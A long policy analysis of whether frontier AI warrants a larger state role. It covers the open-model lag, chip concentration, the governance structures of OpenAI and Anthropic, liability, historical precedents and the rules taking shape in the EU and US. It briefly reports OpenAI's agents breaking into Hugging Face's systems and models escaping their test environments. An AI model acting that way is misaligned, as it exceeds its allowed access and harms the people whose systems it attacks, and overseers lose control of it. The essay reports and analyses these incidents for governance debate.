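AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On narrow hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025. DeepSeek's V4-Pro also matched older closed models, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

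I would not read a trend into these figures. Epoch's general lag grew by a month, AISI's estimate for hacking fell from an earlier six to ten months, and the October figure uses a newer model and different tests. The method can also exaggerate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to cross a threshold on a benchmark often had some luck. Benchmarks usually include more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances to be lucky.

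The lag between open and closed models also describes only the past. Today's best open model matches a closed model from four months ago, but nobody knows how long an open model will take to match a closed model released today.

In August 2025 Epoch estimated that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. Few companies can catch up this fast, but once one of them publishes its model's weights, many people can run the model.

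### Who controls chips and data centres

The supply of computing is even more concentrated. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between six and 59 manufacturers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips.

Some companies that supply computing power also own stakes in the developers. Microsoft, which rents out data centres, held about 27% of OpenAI in October 2025, and the chip designer Nvidia has invested in Anthropic and dozens of other AI companies. There are therefore fewer separate interests than companies.

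Controlling access to computing power affects more developers than regulating only the leaders, because the followers need chips too. American controls on chip exports are based on this reasoning. Such control works best before a model is trained, since running a finished model takes far fewer chips than creating one. Belfield also warns that his approach would become much less effective if better algorithms made frontier training cheap, or if developers learned to spread training across many small sites.

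### Who owns and governs the companies

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which still formally controls the company, OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. In October 2025 the Foundation held 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft, while other investors and current and former staff held 47%.

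The Foundation can dismiss the company's directors, but it is less independent of them than its powers suggest. At the time of the restructuring, seven of its eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee. One of the seven was due to leave the company's board within a year.

The Foundation's wealth also depends on the company. It started 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with OpenAI shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion, according to a tax filing cited in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). A safety decision that halved OpenAI's value would cost the Foundation tens of billions. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the Foundation should have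 received more than half the shares. That would have given it more to spend on its mission, but also more to lose from a strict safety decision. It would not have given the Foundation more power to appoint the board, since it already appointed every member.

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. A board can have the legal right to remove a chief executive but be unable to use it without losing the company's staff.

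Anthropic separates votes from ownership in a different way. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after what CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) describes as a record sale. The company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of that day, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Buyers in the sale received roughly 5% of the company and very little say in how it is run.

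Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports from the prospectus that Anthropic's seven co-founders control Founder LLC, whose single special share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. It also reports that another special share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five independent trustees, elect and remove a majority of the board. The trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, so it would have to act through the directors it chooses.

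Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC and the majority decides, so four of them can decide any general shareholder vote. Each founder owned about 3.2% of the ordinary shares after the sale, according to Financial Express. The trust's share carries no right to profits, so it is better placed than OpenAI's Foundation to accept a costly safety decision, though there is no known case of it overruling the founders on one.

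Individuals have even more control at other companies. SpaceX's share sale in June concentrated power in Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin control Alphabet, Google's parent company, in the same way.

These arrangements protect executives from investors who want faster profits. Anthropic's prospectus warns that its mission may lead it to make decisions that hurt the share price, and *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell, 2026) reports that Altman postponed OpenAI's share sale because of safety concerns. But the same arrangements would also protect executives who made a reckless decision, and the public elects neither the trustees nor the Foundation's directors.

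### A dangerous capability in January

Suppose that in January one developer's new model can break into hospital networks without expert help, and that open-weight models trail by four months. A rule requires leading developers to test for this ability, limit who can use a model that has it, and protect the weights from theft. If the rule works, criminals cannot use such a model until May, when a company outside the rule's reach publishes an equally capable one that anyone can download. From then on the rule no longer keeps this ability from criminals, though it still binds the first developer.

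The value of the delay depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose it takes six weeks to confirm the danger, give trusted defenders access and produce fixes for the flaws they find. Hospitals then have two and a half months to install the fixes. If a constant share of the hospitals still at risk does so each month, this is how many remain exposed when the open-weight model appears:

| Share installing the fixes each month | Still exposed, four-month lag | Still exposed, seven-month lag |
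|---|---|---|
| 20% | 57% | 29% |
| 50% | 18% | 2% |

Without the rule, every hospital would have been exposed in January. But with a four-month lag and slow hospitals, faster repairs (from 57% to 18%) help more than three extra months of delay (from 57% to 29%).

In 2026, Anthropic let selected partners use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before the model's public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that AI found many of these flaws. Disclosed flaws also haven't necessarily been repaired.

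Publishing a security fix can even help attackers until users receive the update. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned public Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. A developer can find a flaw months before its rivals could and still lose that advantage in the last few days if the update reaches users too slowly.

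The May date is uncertain in both directions. Epoch's four-month figure is an average for general ability, and its latest figure for hacking is longer. A thief who copied the weights in January could remove the lag. The rule itself might lengthen the lag if followers rely on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers), because they would have fewer answers to copy.

By May the leading developer may also have a new model with a new dangerous ability, and the rule then provides another delay. A rule on the leaders is therefore much more useful as a warning period that restarts with each advance than as a permanent barrier.

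### Oversight, private power and resilience

Having so few frontier developers makes oversight practical. Belfield expected governments to be able to concentrate on five to ten very large companies, each capable of a frontier training run only once or twice a year, in data centres too big to hide. The small number of developers also makes private power worrying, because a few executives and founders can make decisions that affect everyone, and shareholders often cannot outvote them.

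Other developers' ability to catch up weakens the case for relying on control of the frontier companies. jhallard calls a model that a government compels a company to provide a "depreciating asset", which would fall behind the frontier within a quarter. Rules can also fail to cover the developers that are catching up. The White House's voluntary review of models for hacking risks reportedly does not cover open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

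People disagree about whether open-weight models help or harm resilience. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can. Unlike most hospitals, Hugging Face employs people who can start using a new model during an attack.

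How much catch-up matters depends on the source of the danger. If an ability is dangerous whoever has it, such as hacking hospitals, regulating the leading developers mainly gives people time to fix vulnerabilities before others catch up. If the danger comes from being ahead, as when one company automates its research and pulls far ahead of the rest, a follower four months behind doesn't have the same power, so overseeing a few companies addresses the problem directly. The state then also has to examine how developers use their unreleased models, which the published record of catch-up doesn't cover.

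## Whether great importance justifies a larger role for the state

There are few enough frontier developers that supervising them is practical for a government, but that doesn't mean a government should. The argument needs separate support for step 3, that private decisions will go badly in some identifiable way, and for step 4, that the state can do better.

AI's importance doesn't by itself justify a larger role for the state, because it magnifies the effects of good and bad decisions alike. Suppose companies left alone would achieve 60% of a technology's possible benefit, while a government in charge would achieve 50%. If the technology turns out to matter ten times as much, the advantage of leaving it to the companies is also ten times as large. If the government would instead achieve 70%, greater importance would strengthen the case for putting it in charge.

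European rulers thought the printing press was too important to leave outside state control. England required publishers to get official permission to print for much of the 16th and 17th centuries, until Parliament let the licensing law lapse in 1695. The rulers were right that the press was important, but few people now think censors improved what was printed.

### Reasons that could link importance to the state

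The most familiar reason for a state role is that the people who decide about a risk don't bear all of it. If a model helps criminals attack hospitals, its developer has earned revenue from it, but patients suffer most of the harm. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that shares more fully in society's gains than in its losses. For illustration, suppose a release will bring society either a gain of 100 or a loss of 100, and the company receives all of the gain but bears only a fifth of the loss. The release benefits society on average only if the chance of a loss is below 50%, but it benefits the company on average as long as that chance is below about 83%.

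Courts could close much of this gap by making the company pay. Bullock (2026) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil for strict liability, under which a victim need not prove carelessness, along with punitive damages and compulsory insurance. A company that expected to pay the full loss would draw the line at 50% too, and no official would have to judge the model. But a court can't collect more than the company and its insurer own, and nobody could sue after a permanent loss of control. Victims may also be unable to prove which model an attacker used. Liability therefore suits ordinary harms, but very large or untraceable ones need rules that apply beforehand.

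A company may also recognize a danger but be unable to act on it alone. Suppose two developers would both prefer to spend three more months on testing, but either would lose its customers to the other if it waited alone. Both then release early. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* lists this pressure among the reasons markets can underinvest in safety. A rule that binds both developers removes the pressure without requiring them to trust each other.

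The difficulty is that the rule applies only within the United States. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race between the United States and China will intensify, and one of its contributors, Sarah Kreps, argues that faster development could make relations between them more stable. If so, slowing American companies would be a mistake. However, Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average, so a single three-month delay would use up less than half of the American lead, although a delay that grew with every model would eventually use up all of it.

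Governments can also race to develop AI, so moving decisions from companies to the state may only change who is racing. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a warning that rivals can't be expected to find a proposal fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. It also cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who argue that secrecy can damage an organisation's own deliberation and the trust that cooperation requires. A state that takes charge of AI for military reasons is likely to develop it more secretly.

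National defence is nevertheless a duty that governments can't hand to companies. Winter and Bullock assume that a transformative technology with military uses will eventually need some governance, which is hard to dispute. But officials can invoke national security for almost anything, and sometimes they make security worse.

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, gives the example of encryption. In the 1970s the National Security Agency feared that the spread of strong encryption abroad would hinder its eavesdropping, so it tried to stop public funding for encryption research and warned the organisers of a symposium that they would break arms-export rules. For about two decades the government treated encryption products as munitions and restricted exports of strong ones. The restrictions probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but determined users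 obtained it anyway, and some evidence suggests that American software companies lost sales. Developers also built weak "export-grade" encryption into technical standards, which left flaws that researchers were still finding in 2023.

Encryption probably posed a smaller threat than the ones people fear from AI, as Vermeer notes, so its history doesn't rule out controls on dangerous models. The NSA also did better for a time after it began consulting academics in 1979. The agency and the academics agreed that some security review was legitimate, and they agreed on its limits. The controls later lost support as commercial uses grew and companies felt excluded from the decisions.

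The argument from democratic legitimacy is that even a company that makes excellent decisions makes them for people who never chose it. But a president could also block a model by emergency order without consulting voters, just as a chief executive could. Voters can remove the president, unlike the chief executive, but that may come years too late. The argument therefore favours laws that a legislature debates and courts can review over giving officials the powers that company executives have now.

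Another question is who gets the money. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for public ownership of half of the large AI companies. Adam Thierer, in a June 2026 essay for the R Street Institute, recommends broad-based taxes instead. A state can tax a company without directing it, but taxes have gaps. A tax on profits collects little from a company that spends far more than it earns, as OpenAI does, even while its shares make their owners rich. A tax on capital gains can fill part of that gap when the owners sell. Fairness is a good reason to share the gains, but not to have officials decide how companies train their models.

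### What drove policy towards earlier technologies

American governments have treated important technologies in very different ways, usually because of a particular feature of each. The table compares five of these technologies with frontier AI.

| Technology | What the state did | Feature behind the policy | Does frontier AI share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | State monopoly from 1946; private reactors under licence from 1954 | A weapon that requires scarce, traceable material | During training, which needs many chips; much less once a model exists |
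| Electricity | Regulators set prices for local monopolies | One network of wires costs less than two | Not among developers, who compete; more so among chip suppliers |
| Aviation | Officials certify aircraft designs | Passengers can't judge safety, and engineers can test for it | Users can't judge safety, but the tests are much weaker |
| The internet | Public funding, then private operation | High early risk for investors and no obvious danger | No: private money is plentiful, and warnings came early |
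| Recombinant DNA | Researchers paused, then guidelines followed | A small community agreed on a specific hazard | There are few developers, but they don't agree on the danger |

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a civilian commission ownership of all fissile material and related technical information. Vermeer recounts that some American policymakers expected the national monopoly to last for the foreseeable future, but it ended in 1949. In 1954, after companies lobbied for a larger part in nuclear power, Congress let private firms build and run reactors under licence but kept weapons under state control. Controls on the spread of nuclear weapons worked better than many feared. President Kennedy thought that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only ten have built them. Those controls focused on fissile material, tests and missiles, which inspectors can monitor more easily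 than knowledge.

A government can count the chips needed to train a frontier AI model, but the finished model is a file that can be copied. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* accepts that AI, like nuclear technology, poses irreversible risks, but notes that models spread cheaply once someone has released the weights.

Aviation is the most instructive precedent because the American government regulated it in two ways and later abandoned one. Safety officials certified aircraft designs, and the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled routes and fares. In the late 1970s, President Carter put the economist Alfred Kahn in charge of the board. According to the R Street Institute, Kahn concluded that the airlines had such a strong hold over the board that only abolishing it would help passengers. Congress closed the board but kept safety certification. A technology can be important enough to regulate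 without the state making every decision about it.

Frontier models would be hard to certify the way aircraft are. Engineers can calculate the load a wing must bear and test the wing beyond that load, but a developer can't list everything a new model will be able to do. A certificate for a model would therefore guarantee much less than one for an aircraft.

The internet is the usual example of government restraint, although public money paid for its early development. Its central protocol appeared in 1974, and in 1995 the National Science Foundation stopped funding its main American network and left the infrastructure to private companies. Vermeer suggests that this may be a best case for a partnership led by private companies, but adds that nobody saw an obvious threat to human safety when the internet began. The internet also illustrates the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people can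 easily change a technology while it is new but can't see its effects until it has become hard to change.

Biologists restricted research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, before their governments did. In the early 1970s they feared that modified microbes might spread and cause cancer, so they voluntarily stopped certain experiments. In 1975 about 140 people, including lawyers, journalists and a Soviet delegation, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume the research under restrictions that soon became part of American guidelines. Self-restraint worked less well once the field was larger, more money was at stake and ethical disagreements were deeper. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies, which broke his country's rules. Other researchers had known about the work and had not stopped him.

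Vermeer concludes that the right precedent depends on how AI develops. Nuclear-style controls might suit dangerous systems that need scarce hardware, while the internet's light governance would suit systems that pose little risk. For systems that are dangerous but cheap to build, he prefers shared norms like those in genetics and warns against repeating the encryption controls. The right precedent for the same ability can change within months. A model that can attack hospitals resembles nuclear technology when only one company has it, but is closer to encryption software once anyone can download an equivalent.

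### The general case against state control

All these policies depended on officials knowing enough to choose well. Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before* reports that Brianna Rosen, who has worked at the White House, thinks governments see too little of frontier systems, especially unreleased ones, and lack the technical staff to oversee them. New laws could also target the wrong things. In their original essay, quoted in a Jotwell review, Narayanan and Kapoor draw a comparison with people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

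Some of this ignorance is a choice. Bullock notes that Britain's AI Security Institute receives ten times the funding of its American counterpart, although Britain has a much smaller economy and AI industry. Rosen still thinks companies need government help and better incentives. Officials' limited knowledge is therefore a reason for them to learn before they take on detailed decisions, and a strong reason not to run a frontier developer in the meantime.

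Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates, is harder to fix with more funding. Thierer quotes Kahn's 1971 explanation that a commission responsible for an industry's performance depends on the existing companies to deliver it, and so comes to "identify the interest of the public with that of the existing companies". This can happen without bribery. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics in the 1960s thought its safety rules too weak, and in 1975 separate agencies took over the two tasks.

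Regulatory capture is a particular danger with frontier AI because there are so few developers. A regulator can concentrate on five companies, but it can also come to depend on them for information, future jobs for its staff and the national lead over China. If the government owned shares in them, it would lose money whenever its safety rules lowered their value.

Thierer also argues that competition reveals what officials can't know in advance, such as which companies deserve support and which designs will work. Some of today's leading AI companies were unknown to the public a few years ago, and a state that had chosen national champions then might have missed them. Delay harms people too, including patients who would have benefited from an earlier drug. However, his essay gives no estimate of these losses. It also treats lost innovation as a loss to society, which is true only when an innovation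 does more good than harm to everyone it affects.

His evidence on abuse of power is recent. Within a year, the Trump administration acquired stakes or special "golden shares" in about a dozen companies, and it used its powers over U.S. Steel to stop it from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission threatened broadcasters' licences over their reporting of the Iran war and over comments by late-night hosts. A government with similar power over AI companies could press them to change the answers hundreds of millions of people get from their models. According to a reader's comment on Bullock's essay, the Supreme Court also ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission in June 2026, so the president can now dismiss its members at will.

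Most of these examples involve officials who can reward or punish a particular company. They count heavily against public ownership and discretionary licences, and less against a court-enforced rule that applies to every developer. Thierer himself accepts "generally applicable regulations". The R Street Institute essay links to Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience as a more sensible approach, although resilience as they propose it requires considerable public spending and better coordination between agencies.

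### Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan in May 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who argued in May that AI could be normal for the economy and still require abnormal government. Thompson noted that normal technologies have often needed the state too. Railways and oil produced monopolies that warranted government intervention, and meatpacking and coal mining were dangerous until governments regulated them. So even if AI develops as earlier technologies did, there is no reason to expect government to be passive.

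He went further on AI. As Kapoor and Narayanan reconstruct his argument, AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies because it develops dangerous abilities that even its developers don't foresee. Cyberattacks and biological weapons are the early examples, and others could follow quickly. The government may then have to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous, even while growth and employment look ordinary.

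Kapoor and Narayanan replied on 21 May in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published. They call an intervention more extraordinary the more it has of three features:

- it restricts activity because of harms that people anticipate but nobody has demonstrated;
- it burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that criminals misuse;
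- it bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration.

They don't reject every such measure, but they want stronger justification as these features accumulate. Voluntary testing before release is low on their scale. They call chip export controls modest, though not very effective at keeping dangerous abilities from spreading. Licences for every new model and bans on open-weight models are much higher on the scale.

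Kapoor and Narayanan's main objection is that restrictions would have to keep growing. Nuclear controls needed inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and at times military force, even though enriched uranium is hard to obtain. Since rivals can match a frontier model within months, a government determined to stop the spread of AI abilities would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps even the movement of researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of intervention where they would stop, and recall that after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have criminalised distributing any bomb-making information online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime.

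They would spend the effort on resilience instead. For cyberattacks, this means using AI to find flaws in the systems of schools, hospitals and power grids, and paying experts who report flaws. For biological attacks, it means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which also protects against attackers who don't use AI. They point out that automated tools have for years outperformed people at finding software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders gained from them because they had better access to their own systems.

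That precedent is weaker than it looks, because the older tools found flaws but generally left a person to plan and carry out the attack, whereas AI agents can do more of that work themselves. Resilience also works best against harms that people can already describe. Hospitals can keep backups and governments can build early-warning systems, but neither can install a fix for a danger that nobody has identified, and such dangers were Thompson's main concern.

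The second feature on their list also fits some harms poorly. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face two months later, there was no outside criminal to blame, so a restriction on OpenAI would have burdened the company whose systems did the damage. And if the danger comes from one developer pulling far ahead of everyone else, improving hospitals' defenses would do little to reduce it.

Still, Kapoor and Narayanan are right that a delay has limited value if nobody uses it to fix anything. They also accept that restricting access may help in the short run, so the disagreement is partly about where to spend money and political effort. They admit in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that their own approach, resilience, needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, which Washington isn't known for doing well, while the president can restrict a few companies alone.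 The state's weakness therefore counts against both approaches, though not equally. A failed resilience programme mostly wastes money and leaves hospitals exposed, whereas a failed licensing system can also block useful products and leave officials with powers they may abuse.

### How competence changes the decision

A simple illustration with invented numbers shows how much depends on the state's ability to act well. Suppose AI proves extraordinary with probability *p* and ordinary otherwise. Intervention costs *c* if AI proves ordinary. If AI proves extraordinary, the state acts well with probability *q* and gains *b* for society, but otherwise it does harm *d*. The expected value of intervening, compared with doing nothing, is

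*p*(*qb* − (1 − *q*)*d*) − (1 − *p*)*c*

This is positive when

*p* > *c* ÷ (*c* + *qb* − (1 − *q*)*d*)

provided that *qb* is greater than (1 − *q*)*d*. If it isn't, intervention does more harm than good on average even when AI proves extraordinary, and so it never pays.

Let *c* be 5, *b* be 50 and *d* be 20. If the state has an even chance of acting well, the expected gain in the extraordinary case is 25 − 10 = 15, and the threshold is 5/20, or 25%. The table gives the threshold for other levels of competence.

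| Chance that the state acts well (*q*) | Intervention pays if the chance of extraordinary AI exceeds |
|---|---|
| 10% | Never pays |
| 30% | 83% |
| 40% | 38% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 70% | 15% |
| 90% | 10% |

The experts in the LEAP survey gave a 35% chance that AI would rank with agriculture or higher by 2040, and the superforecasters gave about 32%. If these figures stand in for *p*, both groups should favour intervention when *q* is 50% and oppose it when *q* is 40%. A modest change in *q*, the estimate of the state's competence, therefore reverses the decision, while switching between the two forecasts does not. Forecasters have spent thousands of hours estimating *p*, but hardly anyone has tried to estimate *q*.

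The two probabilities may also be connected. The stranger the situation AI creates, the less officials can rely on experience, so *q* may be lowest when *b* is largest. The value of *q* can also vary by task. The same state might be good at testing models for hacking ability, mediocre at licensing them and bad at building them. A low opinion of government in general is therefore no reason to reject every kind of state involvement.

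### Reversible steps and commitments triggered by evidence

The example treats intervention as a one-time choice, but governments can also start with a smaller step that they can undo. Suppose such a step has a value of −1 if AI proves ordinary, 20 if AI proves extraordinary and the state acts well, and −5 if AI proves extraordinary and the state acts badly. With a 35% chance of extraordinary AI, the expected values are as follows.

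| Chance that the state acts well | Large intervention | Small, reversible step |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −7.8 | −1.5 |
| 40% | −0.5 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 6.9 | 3.7 |

A highly competent state would do better with the large intervention. A state that doesn't know how competent it is would be safer taking the small step, and its officials may learn enough from doing so to make a later intervention more likely to succeed.

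Winter and Bullock call a strategy of this kind "radical optionality". They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and build the ability to regulate well later, by hiring experts, collecting information from developers, protecting whistleblowers and learning to test models. They expect the burden on companies to be negligible, with taxpayers bearing most of the cost. The strategy relies on the assumption that capable institutions take a long time to build, so a government that waits for clear evidence of danger may have nobody ready to respond.

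Bullock acknowledges that to a libertarian this looks like giving the government a tool and promising that it won't invent reasons to use it. He can't rule out abuse, but he argues that if rapid AI progress sharply increases public demand for regulation, companies might prefer a government that can regulate in a competent, targeted way. That is plausible, but it is a stronger argument for building expertise than for granting broad legal powers in advance.

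Koh and Sanguanmoo analyse a stronger measure, an adaptive speed limit. People learn about a technology by using it more widely and by waiting for its effects to appear. In their model, wider use can't be undone, and waiting delays the benefits. The regulator therefore caps how far a company may scale up the technology in each period and adjusts later caps as evidence arrives.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) proves that a policy that sets a cap and lets the company choose to stay below it gives the best guaranteed result, even when the company knows more than the regulator and the regulator can't tell how much more. The company is at least as eager to go ahead as society is, so if it stays below the cap, it has usually learned something that would make society cautious too. The cap matters when the company is hopeful enough to continue but society, holding the same beliefs, would stop.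 The paper calls this "weak optimism" and finds that without a hard limit, the worst-case result can then be unboundedly bad.

This partly answers the objection that governments know too little, since a regulator can set a useful limit without matching the company's knowledge. But the proof assumes a single company, perfect enforcement and a regulator who wants what is best for society. Foreign competitors or a captured regulator could change the result.

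A government can also commit in advance to act on particular evidence. For example, it might announce that if two independent laboratories find that a model can break into a realistic hospital network without help, the developer must limit access until hospitals have had 60 days to install fixes. The rule would expire after three years if no model had been found able to do this. People who disagree about AI's future can support such a rule, because those who think the danger is remote expect the rule to apply rarely. Companies can plan for it, and officials can less easily single out a company they dislike.

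Such commitments work only for dangers that someone can measure before they cause harm. Tests can miss abilities, and there is no accepted test for whether one company has become too powerful. Thresholds also go out of date, so Winter and Bullock want definitions that regulators can update faster than a legislature can amend a statute. But that flexibility gives officials more of the discretion that Thierer fears.

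Both AI releases and government restrictions vary in how easily they can be reversed. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. A government can end a two-month delay on schedule, but patients who needed a treatment during those months may not recover the lost time. Agencies can also outlive their purpose; the Civil Aeronautics Board lasted more than 40 years. An expiry date makes new powers easier to undo, because officials who want to keep them must persuade the legislature again.

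## Oversight through disclosure, testing, audits and licences

A rule that takes effect when tests find a danger works only if officials learn of the danger in time and have the authority to respond. Some oversight tools give the state information, and others give it authority to act. The table orders them roughly by how much power they give the state to stop a release.

| Instrument | What it gives the state | Can the state stop a release? |
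|---|---|---|
| Liability | Nothing in advance; courts make the developer pay for harm afterwards | No, though the prospect of damages may deter one |
| Published safety framework | A written promise about tests and safeguards, which officials can compare with what the company does | No |
| Incident reports | Notice that something has gone wrong | No |
| Independent audit | An outsider's view of whether the safeguards work | Only if a rule makes release depend on the result |
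| Pre-release testing | Its own evidence about the model | Only with a further power |
| Stop order | Authority to restrict or withdraw a model | Yes, if officials act |
| Licence | A ban on release until officials approve | Yes, even if officials do nothing |

When officials are slow to examine models, licensing delays releases, while a system with only stop orders lets unexamined models go on sale. Suppose five developers each release four models a year, and a government team needs 45 days to examine one. Examining all 20 would take 900 days of work a year, but two teams can supply only 730, so they would fall behind by nearly four models a year. Under licensing, those models would wait in a growing queue.

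### Europe's duties and powers

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based and whether or not they charge for it, according to European Commission guidance. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable* reports that under the Commission's guidelines, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

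The Act places further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. Frontier models passed that level long ago. Their providers must notify the Commission's AI Office, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The risks include biological and chemical attacks, hacking and loss of control.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations, require corrections and impose fines. The European Commission's *Article 93* text also allows the Commission to "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". A provider that ignores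 the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

So far the Commission has only requested information. The AI Office sent its first formal, legally binding requests in late August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

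On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped their test environments. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reports that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Act exempts some research activity, so the companies may argue that accidents during internal tests fall outside it. The same sources suggest the Commission could treat the accidents as failures of risk assessment.

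### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and issue a report with each new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally must go to the office too, which gives California some information about unreleased models.

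New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has similar thresholds but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban, leaving a disclosure law.

Illinois has also adopted a frontier safety law, SB 315. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would have replaced all three states' frontier safety laws with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

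The table compares the main state laws with the European Act and with two voluntary federal arrangements.

| Rule | Threshold | Main duty | Largest penalty | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations for the extra duties | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents | 3% of turnover or €15 million | AI Office |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Publish a framework, report incidents | $1 million per violation | Emergency Services receives reports; the Attorney General sues |
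| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Publish a framework, report incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | An office in the financial regulator; the Attorney General sues |
| US order of 2 June | A secret test of hacking ability | None; companies may offer early access | None | National Security Agency |
| White House accord | Frontier models of the six signatories | Internal controls, audits, board oversight | None | An auditor whom the company hires |

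A company with annual revenue of $50 billion could owe the EU $1.5 billion, but California only $1 million per violation. The American state laws therefore rely much more on the threat of damage to a company's reputation, and on private lawsuits that use its published promises as evidence.

### Washington's voluntary review

President Trump had planned to sign an order on 21 May that would have given the government 90 days to review new models. He cancelled the ceremony a few hours beforehand, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks called to object, according to *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026). The order he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days.

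Under the White House's order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered". A developer may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom officials help choose. Public release may come later still. The order expressly authorises no mandatory licence or approval.

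Ten days after Trump signed, the Commerce Department used export-control law to suspend foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In practice, this cut off all public access to the models. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a wider launch.

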